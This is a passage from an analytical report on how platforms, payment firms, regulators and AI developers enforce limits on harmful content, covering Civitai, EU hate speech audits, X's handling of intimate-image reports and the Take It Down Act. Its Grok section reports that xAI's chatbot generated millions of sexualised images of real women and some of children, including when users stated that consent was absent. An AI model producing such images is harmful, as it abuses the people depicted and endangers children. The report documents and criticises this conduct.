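An earlier tightening had a similar effect. Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, examined models whose makers advertised them for purposes that the main sharing sites prohibit or restrict, chiefly sexual content. They found a mass transfer from Civitai to the archive site CivArchive on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai announced its first set of new rules. CivArchive publishes no content policy and mostly links to copies hosted elsewhere, often on Hugging Face. About 12% of the models were still available there after their original sites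 had banned them.

Uploads of such models to Civitai itself barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May. These counts are weak evidence about the effect of the ban on content depicting real people, because the ban came only in the last days of May and the counts also include many kinds of content that Civitai still allowed.

Some activity may have moved from Civitai to 4chan. Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes a Forum*, analysed 282,154 comments from a 4chan community that makes sexual deepfakes. They found a brief rise in talk of models and other tools in July and August 2025, which they call possible displacement. But their data begin on 9 June, after the ban, so they have no earlier baseline for comparison.

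People who could not make the images themselves got little help there. Of 17,702 requests to create an image, only 62 received one in reply. Medeiros and colleagues note that this could push people towards learning to make the images or paying for a commercial "nudify" app.

The ban probably made the models harder to find, though it did not eliminate them. Wang, Xu and Lin found only 935 models of real people across eight sites by May 2026, compared with the 34,439 that Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai alone. The two groups searched differently, and Wang, Xu and Lin would have missed copies with disguised names, so the true fall was surely smaller than these numbers suggest. Still, a beginner who could once have found a model by typing a celebrity's name into a popular site now has to know where the archive is.

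Tensor.Art, a similar service, announced that it too was "temporarily" restricting pornographic models and models of celebrities because of pressure from payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. When processors press several competitors at once, users have fewer places to go. Pornhub's visitors had easy alternatives in 2020 because its main rivals kept their videos.

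### The complaint about lawful content

Payment companies also suppress legal material. In 2025 the game shops Steam and Itch.io came under the same kind of pressure. Steam removed hundreds of games, mostly on themes such as incest. Itch.io, a small company that many students and independent designers use, hid every game marked as sensitive from its search results and deleted some.

Naomi Clark, who chairs New York University's Game Center, described the results in 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games*. The hidden games included some about abusive relationships, trauma and coming out as gay. She cited *Consume Me*, a prize-winning autobiographical game about a teenager with an eating disorder, as an example of a serious game with sensitive content. Clark objected mainly that nobody knew exactly what the payment companies prohibited and that designers had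 no one to hold accountable.

People made a similar complaint about Pornhub's purge. In *The New Campaign for a Sex-Free Internet*, a transgender sex worker called the purge "a huge cultural loss" because some people had posted queer videos anonymously when they did not feel safe using their names. A verification rule removes those videos along with the abusive ones.

The card networks say they object only to illegal material, and Mastercard gave that as its reason for leaving Pornhub. In August 2025 it said that it had not required any restrictions on game sites and that it allowed all lawful purchases. Valve, which owns Steam, answered that processors had cited a Mastercard rule that also covers damage to Mastercard's brand. Both accounts could be true, because a network can write a broad rule and leave processors to interpret it, and a cautious processor may then demand more than the network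 would have.

Civitai's ban is easier to defend than the changes at Itch.io, because people were using Civitai's models to make sexual images of real women without their consent, and the women had few other ways to stop it. Hiding a game about an eating disorder protected no one in particular. But the payment firms used the same power in both cases. At Civitai, too, they first demanded the removal of all adult content, most of which did not depict real people, and the theory of dependence predicts this kind of overreach.

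### Who presses the payment firms

Payment companies are easier to persuade than thousands of websites, so campaigners and officials approach them. In August 2025, 47 state attorneys general wrote to major payment companies, urging them to do more to cut off sellers of deepfake intimate images. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) lists card and cryptocurrency payments among the services that keep the trade in such images going.

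The letter was not an order, but attorneys general can investigate and sue companies, so a payment company has reason to take their requests seriously. Its decision to drop a website may be partly a response to legal risk, even if it looks like a private business choice. An appeals court objected to this kind of indirect pressure in the case of the Illinois sheriff and Backpage. Officials may ask a company to act, but they may not use threats to suppress speech they could not lawfully ban.

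The attorneys general wrote their letter three months after the processor dropped Civitai, so it cannot have caused that decision. Existing criminal law more plausibly influenced the earlier cases. A payment company that knowingly handles money for child abuse material risks prosecution, and Mastercard withdrew from Pornhub as soon as the card company said it had confirmed unlawful content on the site.

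Payment companies do not always respond to legal risk and bad press. For example, they took no comparable action over the sexualised images that xAI's model Grok produced.

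## Audits and monitoring: whether voluntary bans kept being enforced

Twitter banned intimate images shared without consent in 2015, and the ban was still in its rules in 2024, when the company was called X. That year researchers reported 25 nude images under the rule, and X left all of them up for at least three weeks. Reading the rules would not have revealed this. To measure enforcement, someone has to report prohibited content and record what the company does, preferably more than once.

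### Seven rounds of tests under the EU hate speech code

The longest series of such tests comes from the EU's code of conduct on hate speech. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube promised in May 2016 to review most reports within 24 hours, and the European Commission began testing their compliance that autumn. In each round, civil society groups and a few public bodies spent about six weeks reporting posts they considered illegal under their own country's law.

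According to Michalon (2025), in *The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech*, the groups first reported a post as ordinary users. If the company ignored them, they reported it again as "trusted flaggers", a status that gives selected organisations a direct channel to the company. They then sent the results to the Commission.

The figures below come from seven European Commission factsheets. Four are titled *Code of Conduct on countering illegal hate speech online* (December 2016, June 2017, January 2018 and February 2019), and three are titled *Countering illegal hate speech online* (June 2020, October 2021 and November 2022).

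| Round | Dates of the test | Reports | Reviewed within 24 hours | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | October–November 2016 | 600 | 40% | 28.2% |
| 2 | March–May 2017 | 2,575 | 51.4% | 59.1% |
| 3 | November–December 2017 | 2,982 | 81.7% | 70% |
| 4 | November–December 2018 | 4,392 | 88.9% | 71.7% |
| 5 | November–December 2019 | 4,364 | 90.4% | 71% |
| 6 | March–April 2021 | 4,543 | 81% | 62.5% |
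| 7 | March–May 2022 | 3,634 | 64.4% | 63.6% |

The companies missed their target at first, reviewing only 40% of reports within a day. Enforcement then improved for three years, and in 2019 the European Commission announced that its fourth evaluation "confirms self-regulation works".

The share of reports that companies reviewed within a day peaked in the fifth round. The groups sent those reports in late 2019, before the pandemic, though the Commission dates the result to 2020, when it published the figures. By spring 2022 the share had fallen by 26 percentage points. The companies were still keeping their promise, which was only to review a majority within a day. In the European Commission's *EU Code of Conduct against online hate speech* (2022), Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the Commission, called the trend worrying.

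The companies differed widely:

| Company | Reviewed within 24 hours, late 2019 | Reviewed within 24 hours, 2022 | Removed, late 2019 | Removed, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 95.7% | 63.8% | 87.6% | 69.1% |
| Instagram | 91.8% | 56.9% | 42% | 58.4% |
| Twitter | 76.6% | 54.3% | 35.9% | 45.4% |
| YouTube | 81.5% | 83.3% | 79.7% | 90.4% |
| TikTok | Not yet a member | 91.7% | Not yet a member | 60.2% |

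Facebook, Instagram and Twitter all became much slower. Of the four older members, only Facebook removed a smaller share of reported posts in 2022 than in 2019. If it had still removed 87.6%, the overall removal rate would have been about 71%, the same as before. Twitter removed less than half of the reported posts in every round.

The fall in removals may be due more to a change in who sent reports than to a change in how the companies handled them. In the fifth round, a single Lithuanian group sent 1,002 reports, almost a quarter of the total, and the removal rate for Lithuania was 94%. In the sixth round, the same group sent only 260. Without Lithuania, the removal rate would have been about 64% in the fifth round and just over 60% in the sixth, a much smaller drop than the published one.

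The slowdown in reviews is harder to explain away. Even if the companies had reviewed every Lithuanian report within a day in 2019, they would still have reviewed about 88% of the other reports that quickly, far more than the 64% they managed in 2022.

The timing of the slowdown fits the theory that companies regulate themselves to pre-empt legislation. The Commission proposed the Digital Services Act in December 2020, between the fifth and sixth rounds, and EU negotiators agreed on the law during the seventh. Once a law was almost certain, good results under a voluntary code could do little to prevent it, so the companies had less reason to spend money on achieving them.

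But the pandemic also began between the fifth and sixth rounds, and some of the groups thought it had distracted the companies from hate speech. TikTok became faster between 2021 and 2022, although it faced the same upcoming law. It had joined the code only in 2020 and may have had more need to show that it was complying.

### What the tests could miss

The Commission told the companies roughly when each test would take place but not the exact dates, and the groups believed that companies could spot the sudden rise in reports. One participant told Michalon that "no one takes sick leave or goes on holidays" in the relevant departments during a test. A Commission official conceded that the companies were probably aware of the tests but denied that this changed how they behaved.

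The groups checked this by running their own tests at other times, with EU funding. Between 2018 and 2020, a project called sCAN collected data during official and unofficial tests. Michalon used those data to calculate the share of reported posts that each company removed within 24 hours. With few exceptions, the share was higher in the official tests. In an unofficial test in 2021, the companies again mostly did worse than when the Commission was testing them.

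SafeNet, the most ambitious project, began monitoring continuously in 2023 so that companies could not prepare for a particular six-week period. It collected about 1,700 to 7,200 cases per platform. Michalon reports that most companies fell well short of their commitments under the code in 2023 and 2024.

The official figures therefore probably overstate normal enforcement. They may still show whether enforcement was improving or worsening, if the companies made a similar extra effort in every round. They are also averages across countries with very different results. In one unofficial test, platforms reviewed 98% of reports from Estonia and Slovakia but only 2% of the 100 reports from Romania.

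A removal rate below 100% may partly reflect lawful posts rather than failures to enforce the rule. The groups decided what to report as illegal, and no court checked their judgement. In 2022 Facebook disagreed with them about 15.5% of the posts, and Instagram about 16.4%. The companies removed 69.6% of reported posts that called for murder or violence but only 59.1% of those that used defamatory words or pictures about a group, as we would expect if some of the milder posts were lawful.

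Germany's 2017 hate speech law makes it harder to attribute the early improvement to the code alone. The law's removal deadlines took full effect in January 2018, so most of the code's best results date from a time when the same companies risked heavy fines in one of their largest European markets.

The country figures do not show how much the German law mattered. The removal rate in Germany rose from 52% in the first round to 80% in the second and 100% in the third, although the last figure rests on only 45 reports. Over the same three rounds, the rate also rose in countries with no comparable law, from 11% to 74% in Austria and from 4% to 67% in Italy. The German law may have contributed to these increases, because a company that hired moderators and built better reporting tools for Germany could have used them elsewhere, especially in Austria, where people post in the same language.

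### Terrorist content itself

Hate speech is only a stand-in for the terrorist content that the same companies promised to remove. Moderators often need context to judge whether an insult is illegal, and hashes are of little use against newly written posts. A known beheading video is easier to recognise, so the code's results probably understate how well companies remove such videos. The results also cannot show whether enforcement against them weakened after 2019.

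The Brussels Times' *EU enforces 3,400 orders to remove terrorist content in crackdown on extremism* (2026) reports a Commission evaluation of the EU law that sets a one-hour rule for terrorist content. National authorities issued more than 3,400 removal orders between July 2023 and October 2026. As of April 2025, platforms had taken the content down after 92% of orders.

Over the same period, authorities sent almost 190,000 referrals, which ask a platform to remove content voluntarily. They sent about 55 referrals for every order, even though they had the power to compel removal. The 92% applies only to orders, so we can't use it to measure how much more reliably companies comply with orders than with referrals.

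### The hate speech code under the Digital Services Act

The Commission called off the test planned for 2023 while it negotiated a new version of the code. One participant told Michalon that the Commission did not want to put extra pressure on the companies during the talks. The Commission paid for unofficial tests in 2023 and 2024 instead.

The new version became part of the framework of the Digital Services Act on 20 January 2025. Signing is still voluntary, but according to the European Commission's *The Code of conduct on countering illegal hate speech online +* (2025), regulators may now count compliance as a way for the largest platforms to meet their duty to reduce risks. Independent auditors also check those platforms' compliance every year. X signed the new code in the same year that it left the counter-terrorism forum, where membership had no such legal benefit.

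Companies still had a modest target for reviewing reports within 24 hours. Euronews (2025) reported that they had committed to review at least two thirds, but the European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026) used a target of at least 50%. In the first test, in late 2025, the companies reviewed 57.7% within a day and removed 60.6%, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Tiktok's assessment under code of conduct* (2026). The review rate met the 50% target but was below two thirds.

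The Commission warns against adding these figures to the table as an eighth round and concluding that the law had not helped, because it changed the method considerably. All the tested companies except X also considered a significant share of the cases disputed or mistaken, often because the groups had used the wrong reporting channel. Only 241 of the 362 reports TikTok received were valid.

Ordinary users seem to get much worse service than the groups that run the tests. In 2018 the companies removed posts reported by trusted flaggers 4.8 percentage points more often than posts reported through ordinary channels, and by 2022 the gap was 25.4 points. INACH's *digiQ’s 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report*, which covers a Slovak group's work, found that Facebook took a median of 41 days to assess illegal posts that ordinary users reported. TikTok took half an hour but left nearly 80% of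 the posts up, which shows that a company can meet a deadline for reviewing reports without removing much.

### The University of Michigan audit of X

The EU tests tracked a voluntary rule over time but did not compare it directly with a legal duty. *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) made that comparison on X. A woman who finds a nude picture of herself on X can report it under the platform's own rule against nonconsensual nudity, or as a copyright violation if she took the picture. In 2024, only the copyright report was backed by federal law.

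The researchers, most of them at the University of Michigan, used AI to make nude images of five women who did not exist. They used facial recognition and reverse image searches to check that the faces did not resemble real people. They then set up ten similar accounts on X, and each posted all five images, for 50 posts in all.

The researchers reported the 25 posts from five of the accounts as copyright violations and the 25 posts from the other five as nonconsensual nudity. In both cases the reporter wrote that she did not consent to the picture being online and asked X to remove it immediately.

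| | Reported as copyright violation | Reported as nonconsensual nudity |
|---|---|---|
| Images removed within 21 days | 25 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Average time to removal | 20.3 hours | None removed |
| Accounts that X suspended | 5 of 5, temporarily | 0 of 5 |

X's written rule was stricter than the other in one respect, since it called for immediately and permanently suspending anyone who originally posted such an image. But X did not even notify the five accounts that someone had reported them.

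This is the closest thing we have to an experiment comparing a legal duty with a voluntary rule. The same company received reports about the same pictures within a few weeks, and the main difference was whether the report had legal backing. When we compare different companies, or one company in different years, many more differences could explain the results.

The sample was effectively smaller than 50, because X handled reports in batches and removed all the pictures of one woman within minutes of each other. But chance is still an unlikely explanation. If the type of report made no difference and X was going to clear five of the ten accounts anyway, the chance of X picking exactly the five that the researchers had reported for copyright would be 1 in 252, because there are 252 ways to choose five accounts out of ten.

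The two kinds of report also differed in other ways. The researchers sent the copyright reports a week later, for practical reasons, and included a fuller legal statement because X had asked for more information when they tried a shorter one in an earlier test. A copyright report also requires a name, street address and signature, so X may have found it more credible. These differences could plausibly explain a gap of a few days or a few percentage points, but probably not a difference of 25 removals to none.

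We cannot tell from the audit whether X's enforcement had declined. Nobody ran the same test in 2016, and Twitter may have ignored such reports then too. We also cannot generalize from the audit to other platforms, because X may have been unusually lax after Elon Musk shifted its priorities towards free speech.

The pictures also averaged only about eight views each. X might have acted on a picture that thousands of people had seen or that a journalist had asked about. The deepfake bans of 2018 came while reporters were calling the companies, whereas the audit measured what happens to a complaint that, like most victims' complaints, no one else hears about.

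Copyright law is a poor remedy even though it worked in the audit. X gives the reporter's name and address to the person who posted the picture, who may be a former partner she is afraid of. Also, when the researchers posted the same picture twice in an earlier test, X removed only the copy they had reported.

### Where the deepfake makers went

Audits like this one measure enforcement on a platform that has a ban, but they do not track users who leave for other sites. After Reddit closed its deepfakes forum in February 2018, a dedicated website called MrDeepfakes soon became the main place to share and discuss pornographic deepfakes.

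Han, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace*, counted about 43,000 videos on MrDeepFakes in late 2023. The videos depicted about 3,800 people and had more than 1.5 billion views in total. Users could also pay others to make videos. The site's rules allowed only celebrities as targets, but the site hardly enforced this restriction.

Reddit's ban isn't to blame for all of this, because the software improved greatly after 2018 and the number of deepfakes would probably have grown wherever their makers gathered. We also don't know how many of Reddit's subscribers moved to the new site. But the ban did not break up the community for long, and the new site had no wider public or mainstream advertisers to alienate.

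MrDeepfakes closed in early May 2025. According to a notice on the site, it closed because a service provider had permanently withdrawn and data had been lost, and it would not return. The loss of a supplier apparently closed a site that had survived seven years of bad press, as the theory of dependence would predict. The notice did not name the provider or explain why it withdrew. Congress had passed the Take It Down Act about a week earlier, which may have worried the provider.

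Civitai banned models of real people later the same month, which makes it hard to trace where users went next. Medeiros and colleagues found a brief rise in discussion of tools on 4chan that summer, but either event or neither may have caused it.

### The Take It Down Act

Since 19 May 2026, the American Take It Down Act has required platforms that mainly host users' content to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request, whether or not the victim owns the copyright. Platforms must also make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies, which X did not do in the Michigan researchers' earlier test.

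The request must identify the image and include a signature, contact details and a statement that the person shown did not consent. The duty applies no matter who took the picture, and it covers faked images of real people.

The Federal Trade Commission can seek up to $53,088 for each violation. If every ignored report in the Michigan audit had counted as one violation, X would have risked about $1.3 million in penalties, which is not much for a large company. But a platform that ignored 10,000 valid requests would risk more than $530 million, so routinely ignoring them could be far more expensive than hiring people to review them.

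The strongest criticism of the Act is that people will use it to remove lawful material. The Act protects a platform that removes an image in good faith, even if the complaint was wrong, but a platform that leaves the image up may face a penalty. Unlike copyright law, the Act has no procedure for the person who posted the material to contest its removal. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which had campaigned for a federal criminal law for more than a decade, supported the criminal part of the Act but warned that the removal part lacked safeguards against false reports.

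The Michigan audit gives some support both to this worry and to the case for a law. X removed 25 pictures in response to ownership claims made under the names of five invented people. A legal duty made X act quickly without making it check whether the claims were true.

Outsiders will find it hard to measure compliance with the Act, because it does not require platforms to publish how many requests they receive or how quickly they respond. Researchers also cannot reuse the pictures from the Michigan audit, which showed invented women, because the Act protects identifiable people. They would need volunteers willing to have intimate images of themselves, real or faked, posted in public.

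## An AI developer under the same pressures: Grok's sexualised images

In January 2026, four months before American platforms had to remove intimate images on request, people on X were using the chatbot Grok to undress women in photographs. Grok belongs to xAI, a frontier AI developer that Elon Musk controls along with X. It has its own account on X, so users could publicly ask it to alter a picture and get the result as a reply. X had banned such images since it was called Twitter, but now the company's own product was making them.

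The Grok case is the most direct test so far of whether the pressures that led platforms to remove content quickly also work on a frontier AI developer. It is a poor test of purely voluntary restraint, because X already had legal duties in Britain and the EU to reduce the risk of illegal content.

### From the new feature to the limits of 14 January

xAI had already invited sexual uses of Grok. In August 2025 it introduced a "Spicy Mode" for such content, according to TechSpot. On 29 December, X gave users a feature for altering real photographs, and they used it to remove people's clothes, put them in bikinis and pose them sexually, as Newswav recounts.

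X first responded officially on 3 January, after nearly a week of complaints. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) reported that the company blamed users for their prompts and threatened them with suspension, but announced no change to Grok. (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material.)

On 9 January, X limited Grok's image tools to paying subscribers, but people could still edit images for free by other routes, according to the Ars Technica article *X’s half-assed attempt to paywall Grok doesn’t block free image editing*. That weekend, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok. *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*, by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, notes that India had also sent X a formal notice demanding action. Ofcom, the British regulator, opened an investigation on Monday 12 January.

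X announced wider limits on 14 January. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* describes two separate rules:

- Grok's account on X would no longer alter pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for any user in any country.
- Grok would stop generating pictures of real people in bikinis or similar clothing, but only where such pictures were illegal.

The separate Grok app could still undress people in photographs after these changes, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The Internet Watch Foundation found that people had used that app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13, Indicator reported. Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images when users said outright that the person had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). In June, International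 Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described explicit images still on Grok's platform.

X and xAI imposed the wider limits sixteen days after the new feature appeared, faster than the platforms in 2018, which banned deepfakes about two months after the first press report on them. But the platforms had to find and remove what other people had made, whereas xAI could have switched off its own tool on the first day.

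### How many images Grok made

The best-known figures come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit that monitors online abuse. It took a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok posted on X over 11 days from 29 December. It then used AI to help classify them and scaled up the results. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the counts:

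| | In the sample | Share | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sexualised images | 12,995 | 65% | About 3 million |
| Sexualised images of children | 101 | 0.5% | About 23,000 |

The estimate for children rests on few images, so sampling error would give a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000 even if the CCDH had classified every image correctly.

Classification errors could matter more, because sexualised images of children were a small share of the total. If the software wrongly put one in every 500 images in this category and nobody corrected it, those errors would account for about 40 of the 101, and the true total would be nearer 14,000. Age is also hard to judge from a picture, and the person in a generated picture may not exist.

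The CCDH's definition was also broad, counting images of people in swimwear as sexualised. The CCDH did not look at the prompts, so it could not separate altered photographs of real people from pictures of invented ones. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) refers to "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. That is stronger than the estimate supports, because 23,000 is a central estimate, not a minimum, and not every picture in the category was necessarily illegal.

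However, the estimate leaves out everything people made privately in the separate app. Two other counts suggest that the overall scale was real. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that 41% of the posts it reviewed, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. In a separate sample of more than 20,000 images, AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found that 53% showed people in minimal clothing, and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. About 43% of the sample would therefore appear to show women in minimal clothing, which is close to the newspaper's figure.

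Even the lowest estimate for Grok's sexualised images is about forty times the number of videos on MrDeepfakes in late 2023. Grok made the images in under two weeks, though many were much milder than the videos.

X was also slow to take the images down. According to Engadget, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the sample were still accessible on 15 January, the day after X promised to remove such posts.

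### Outrage, advertisers and payment firms

Public outrage alone did not persuade X to withdraw the tool in the first week. The company's statement of 3 January blamed users, and its first restriction left the tool available to anyone who paid. Outrage probably had more effect indirectly, since regulators and senators were responding to the same reports.

The scandal may even have been good for business. Vergnolle cites a March 2026 Le Monde report that French prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value. Although this is only a suspicion, it points to a weakness in the reputation theory, which assumes that such attention costs a company money.

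Accounts of the January changes do not attribute them to advertisers. Advertisers had less spending to withdraw by then, because many had already cut it after Musk bought Twitter in 2022. X had also sued a group of advertisers in 2024, alleging an illegal boycott, so a company that left publicly risked a lawsuit.

The payment firms' response was the most surprising. The Verge's *Payment processors were against CSAM until Grok started making it* contrasts their aggressive record on child sexual abuse material with their conduct towards X. They had cut off Pornhub over abusive videos and Civitai over adult content, but took no comparable public step against X. From 9 January, people were paying X for subscriptions that included the tool at issue, so payment firms were more directly involved in the harm than they had been at Civitai, where most of the disputed content did not depict real people.

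One likely reason is that X is a mainstream company for which sexual images are a sideline. A card network that drops a pornography site loses a small customer and pleases campaigners, but dropping X would cut off millions of ordinary subscribers and start a public fight with one of the richest people in the world. The payment firms' earlier conduct may therefore have depended less on how seriously they take abuse than on how easily they could do without the merchant.

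### Apple's private warning

On 9 January, Senators Wyden, Markey and Luján asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores until the safeguards improved. Both apps remained available, and for three months Apple appeared to have done nothing.

In April, NBC News obtained Apple's reply to the senators. According to iDrop News' *The Grok-Apple Standoff*, Apple had contacted the teams behind X and Grok after receiving complaints. When the developers submitted new versions, Apple decided that X had "substantially resolved its violations" but that Grok had not. It rejected the Grok update and warned that it could remove the app. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* reports that only a second submission passed.

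This fits the theory of supplier dependence quite closely. Apple set a condition for supplying something xAI could not easily replace, and xAI changed its product. Apple's warning also applied to the separate Grok app, which X's rules of 14 January had restricted least.

There are reasons not to read too much into Apple's threat. Apple wrote the account itself, for senators who had accused it of inaction. It could not control what Grok did on the web. If the June report of explicit images is right, the fix Apple accepted also left much of the problem unsolved. MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* (2026) calls the rollout of changes confusing and notes that users could easily bypass some of them.

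The letter also shows that a company can apply pressure privately. In February, Apple's public conduct suggested that it had applied none. Google has not published a reply to the senators, and the payment firms may also have made private demands, so we know only that none of them cut xAI off.

### Regulators and courts

The wording of the January limits is the best evidence that law mattered. Grok stopped generating pictures of real people in bikinis only where such pictures were illegal. A company worried solely about its reputation would have had little reason to vary the limits by country. The worldwide rule for Grok's account on X went further than many countries' laws. Publicity may explain that rule better, because everyone could see what the account posted.

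The dates also fit, though loosely. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened its investigation a week later. California's attorney general announced an investigation into xAI on 14 January, the same day as the wider limits, according to a press release that Common Sense Media (2026) cites. Because so many governments acted in the same ten days, the limits can't be attributed to any one of them.

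Ofcom called the new limits a "welcome development" but kept its investigation open, as the law firm CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* reports. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that the Online Safety Act covers what users share with each other and what they find through search, but generally not a picture that the separate Grok service makes for one person without searching the web. Ofcom could therefore investigate X for spreading the images but could not investigate xAI for creating them. Britain's data protection regulator opened its own inquiry into both companies on 3 February. Creating such an image or asking for one became a crime in Britain on 6 February.

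Ofcom tested X and Grok with its own accounts in February and March, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). In October it narrowed the case to illegal content and stopped investigating whether X had met its duties to protect children from pornography, because X had fixed a fault in its age checks. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) notes that this fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok. By then, nine months after opening the case, Ofcom had not issued even a provisional finding.

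If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. In the most serious continuing cases, it can ask a court to order payment providers or advertisers to withdraw from X. Parliament has given Ofcom a way to impose the two pressures that were missing in January, though Ofcom says the bar for using it is high.

The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced a case on 26 January into whether X had assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports had mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". The case was still unresolved on 3 December 2026. Only weeks before the surge, the Commission had fined X €120 million under the same law over matters such as advertising transparency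 (SCL, *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems*), but the fine evidently did not make X cautious about Grok.

Private lawsuits are moving slowly as well. Plaintiffs in the United States allege that xAI left out "industry-standard guardrails", and plaintiffs in another suit accuse it of training Grok on child sexual abuse material. In July the British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to order permanent safeguards against sexualised images of her (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*).

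These suits may test how far existing law protects a developer whose model makes the images. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, told Fortune (2026) that liability for AI-generated images was unclear. She thought the laws on child sexual abuse material posed the largest legal risk to the company.

### The EU bans nudification systems

The January limits did not prevent new legislation. In May, EU lawmakers and member states agreed to ban AI systems that generate sexualised deepfakes, following the outcry over Grok, according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026). The ban took effect on 2 December 2026.

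The EU ban covers sexual or intimate images made without consent, as well as child sexual abuse material. A company may not put an AI system on the EU market for the purpose of making such images or material. It also may not sell a general system without reasonable measures to prevent them, as the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) explains. The second rule is the relevant one for Grok, which has many other uses. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of suitable measures. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

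Enforcement of the EU ban had barely begun in the first days. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports research that found nine of the ten most popular nudification sites still available in the EU on the afternoon of 2 December. The ten had drawn more than 38 million visits worldwide in October. The Commission had also sent Apple, Google and Meta formal questions about how they keep such tools from spreading. Like the American attorneys general who wrote to payment firms in 2025, it was approaching the companies that small sites depend on.

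Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule when it had not enforced its existing ones. She has a point about X, since the Commission could already have penalised it for failing to assess Grok. But the Digital Services Act governs platforms, so it covers Grok only if the chatbot counts as part of X or as closely tied to it. The new ban applies to the AI system itself, wherever people use it, so xAI cannot escape it by keeping Grok in a separate app.

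### How OpenAI and Google responded to similar trouble

OpenAI had faced a related problem three months earlier. Its Sora video app, launched on 30 September 2025, required users to have a living person's permission to put them in a video. People still made videos with the face and voice of the actor Bryan Cranston, who took the matter to his union, SAG-AFTRA. On 20 October, OpenAI, Cranston, the union and several talent agencies issued a joint statement. OpenAI expressed regret and said it had strengthened its safeguards for people who had not opted in.

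OpenAI thus took 20 days from launch, slightly longer than X's 16, but the two companies responded differently. OpenAI had started with a rule requiring consent, acknowledged that its own system had failed and settled the matter with the people who complained, whereas X blamed its users and then charged them for the tool. The Sora statement is not evidence that the new safeguards worked. Sexual images of children are a more serious harm than unwanted videos of an actor, which makes X's first response harder to excuse.

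Lawfare draws a similar contrast with Google. When Google's Gemini model produced pictures of Black and Asian Nazis, which were embarrassing but legal, the company disabled image generation until it had fixed the problem.

The law does not explain the difference well, because all three developers are American and faced much the same rules at home. It may explain some of the difference indirectly, because a famous actor has lawyers, a union and, in many states, a right to control commercial use of his likeness, and most of the women whose pictures Grok altered had no such backing.

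Musk's ties to the US government are a more plausible factor. He had spent heavily on Donald Trump's 2024 campaign, and federal regulators were quiet about Grok in early January. Bloomberg's *Musk’s X Probed by EU Over Grok’s Spread of Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) noted that the EU's investigation risked more criticism from the White House. Such ties could lower the expected penalty and so weaken xAI's reason to act early. But they did not stop California, Britain or the EU from investigating, and they cannot explain why xAI built a Spicy Mode.

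Dependence on partners is a better explanation. OpenAI had a strong reason to stay on good terms with the studios, agencies and performers whose work people want to see in videos. xAI had no comparable partner in Hollywood, but it did need Apple, and it changed the Grok app when Apple refused the update.

Ownership probably mattered most at the start. One expert quoted by Kotaku said that rival developers make a good-faith effort to prevent such images, whereas xAI is "more of a free-for-all". Internal documents suggest that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, according to a Washington Post report that Vergnolle cites. Musk's control of both X and xAI also removed a check that had worked in 2018, when the image host Gfycat refused deepfakes that Reddit's users were linking to. A separately owned X could have suspended Grok's account, but under Musk it had little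 reason to act against xAI.

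## Compliance records: how frontier developers have kept their safety promises

xAI was not one of the 16 companies that made safety commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and several other developers did sign, so researchers could compare what those companies promised with what they later did. Anthropic has also rewritten its own safety framework several times, and late in 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI held back a model.

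### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. They took the wording of each indicator from the commitments. For the promise to guard model weights, for example, they checked whether a company described how it secured the weights, ran a programme to detect insider threats, and limited access to staff who needed it. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and 0 otherwise.

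Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%. Two people guessing at random, with the same share of ones and zeros, would have agreed about half the time, so the scoring was fairly consistent but still depended a lot on judgement. Much of the disagreement came from the vague commitments, such as a promise to protect children, which could mean blocking abusive images or watching how young children use a chatbot.

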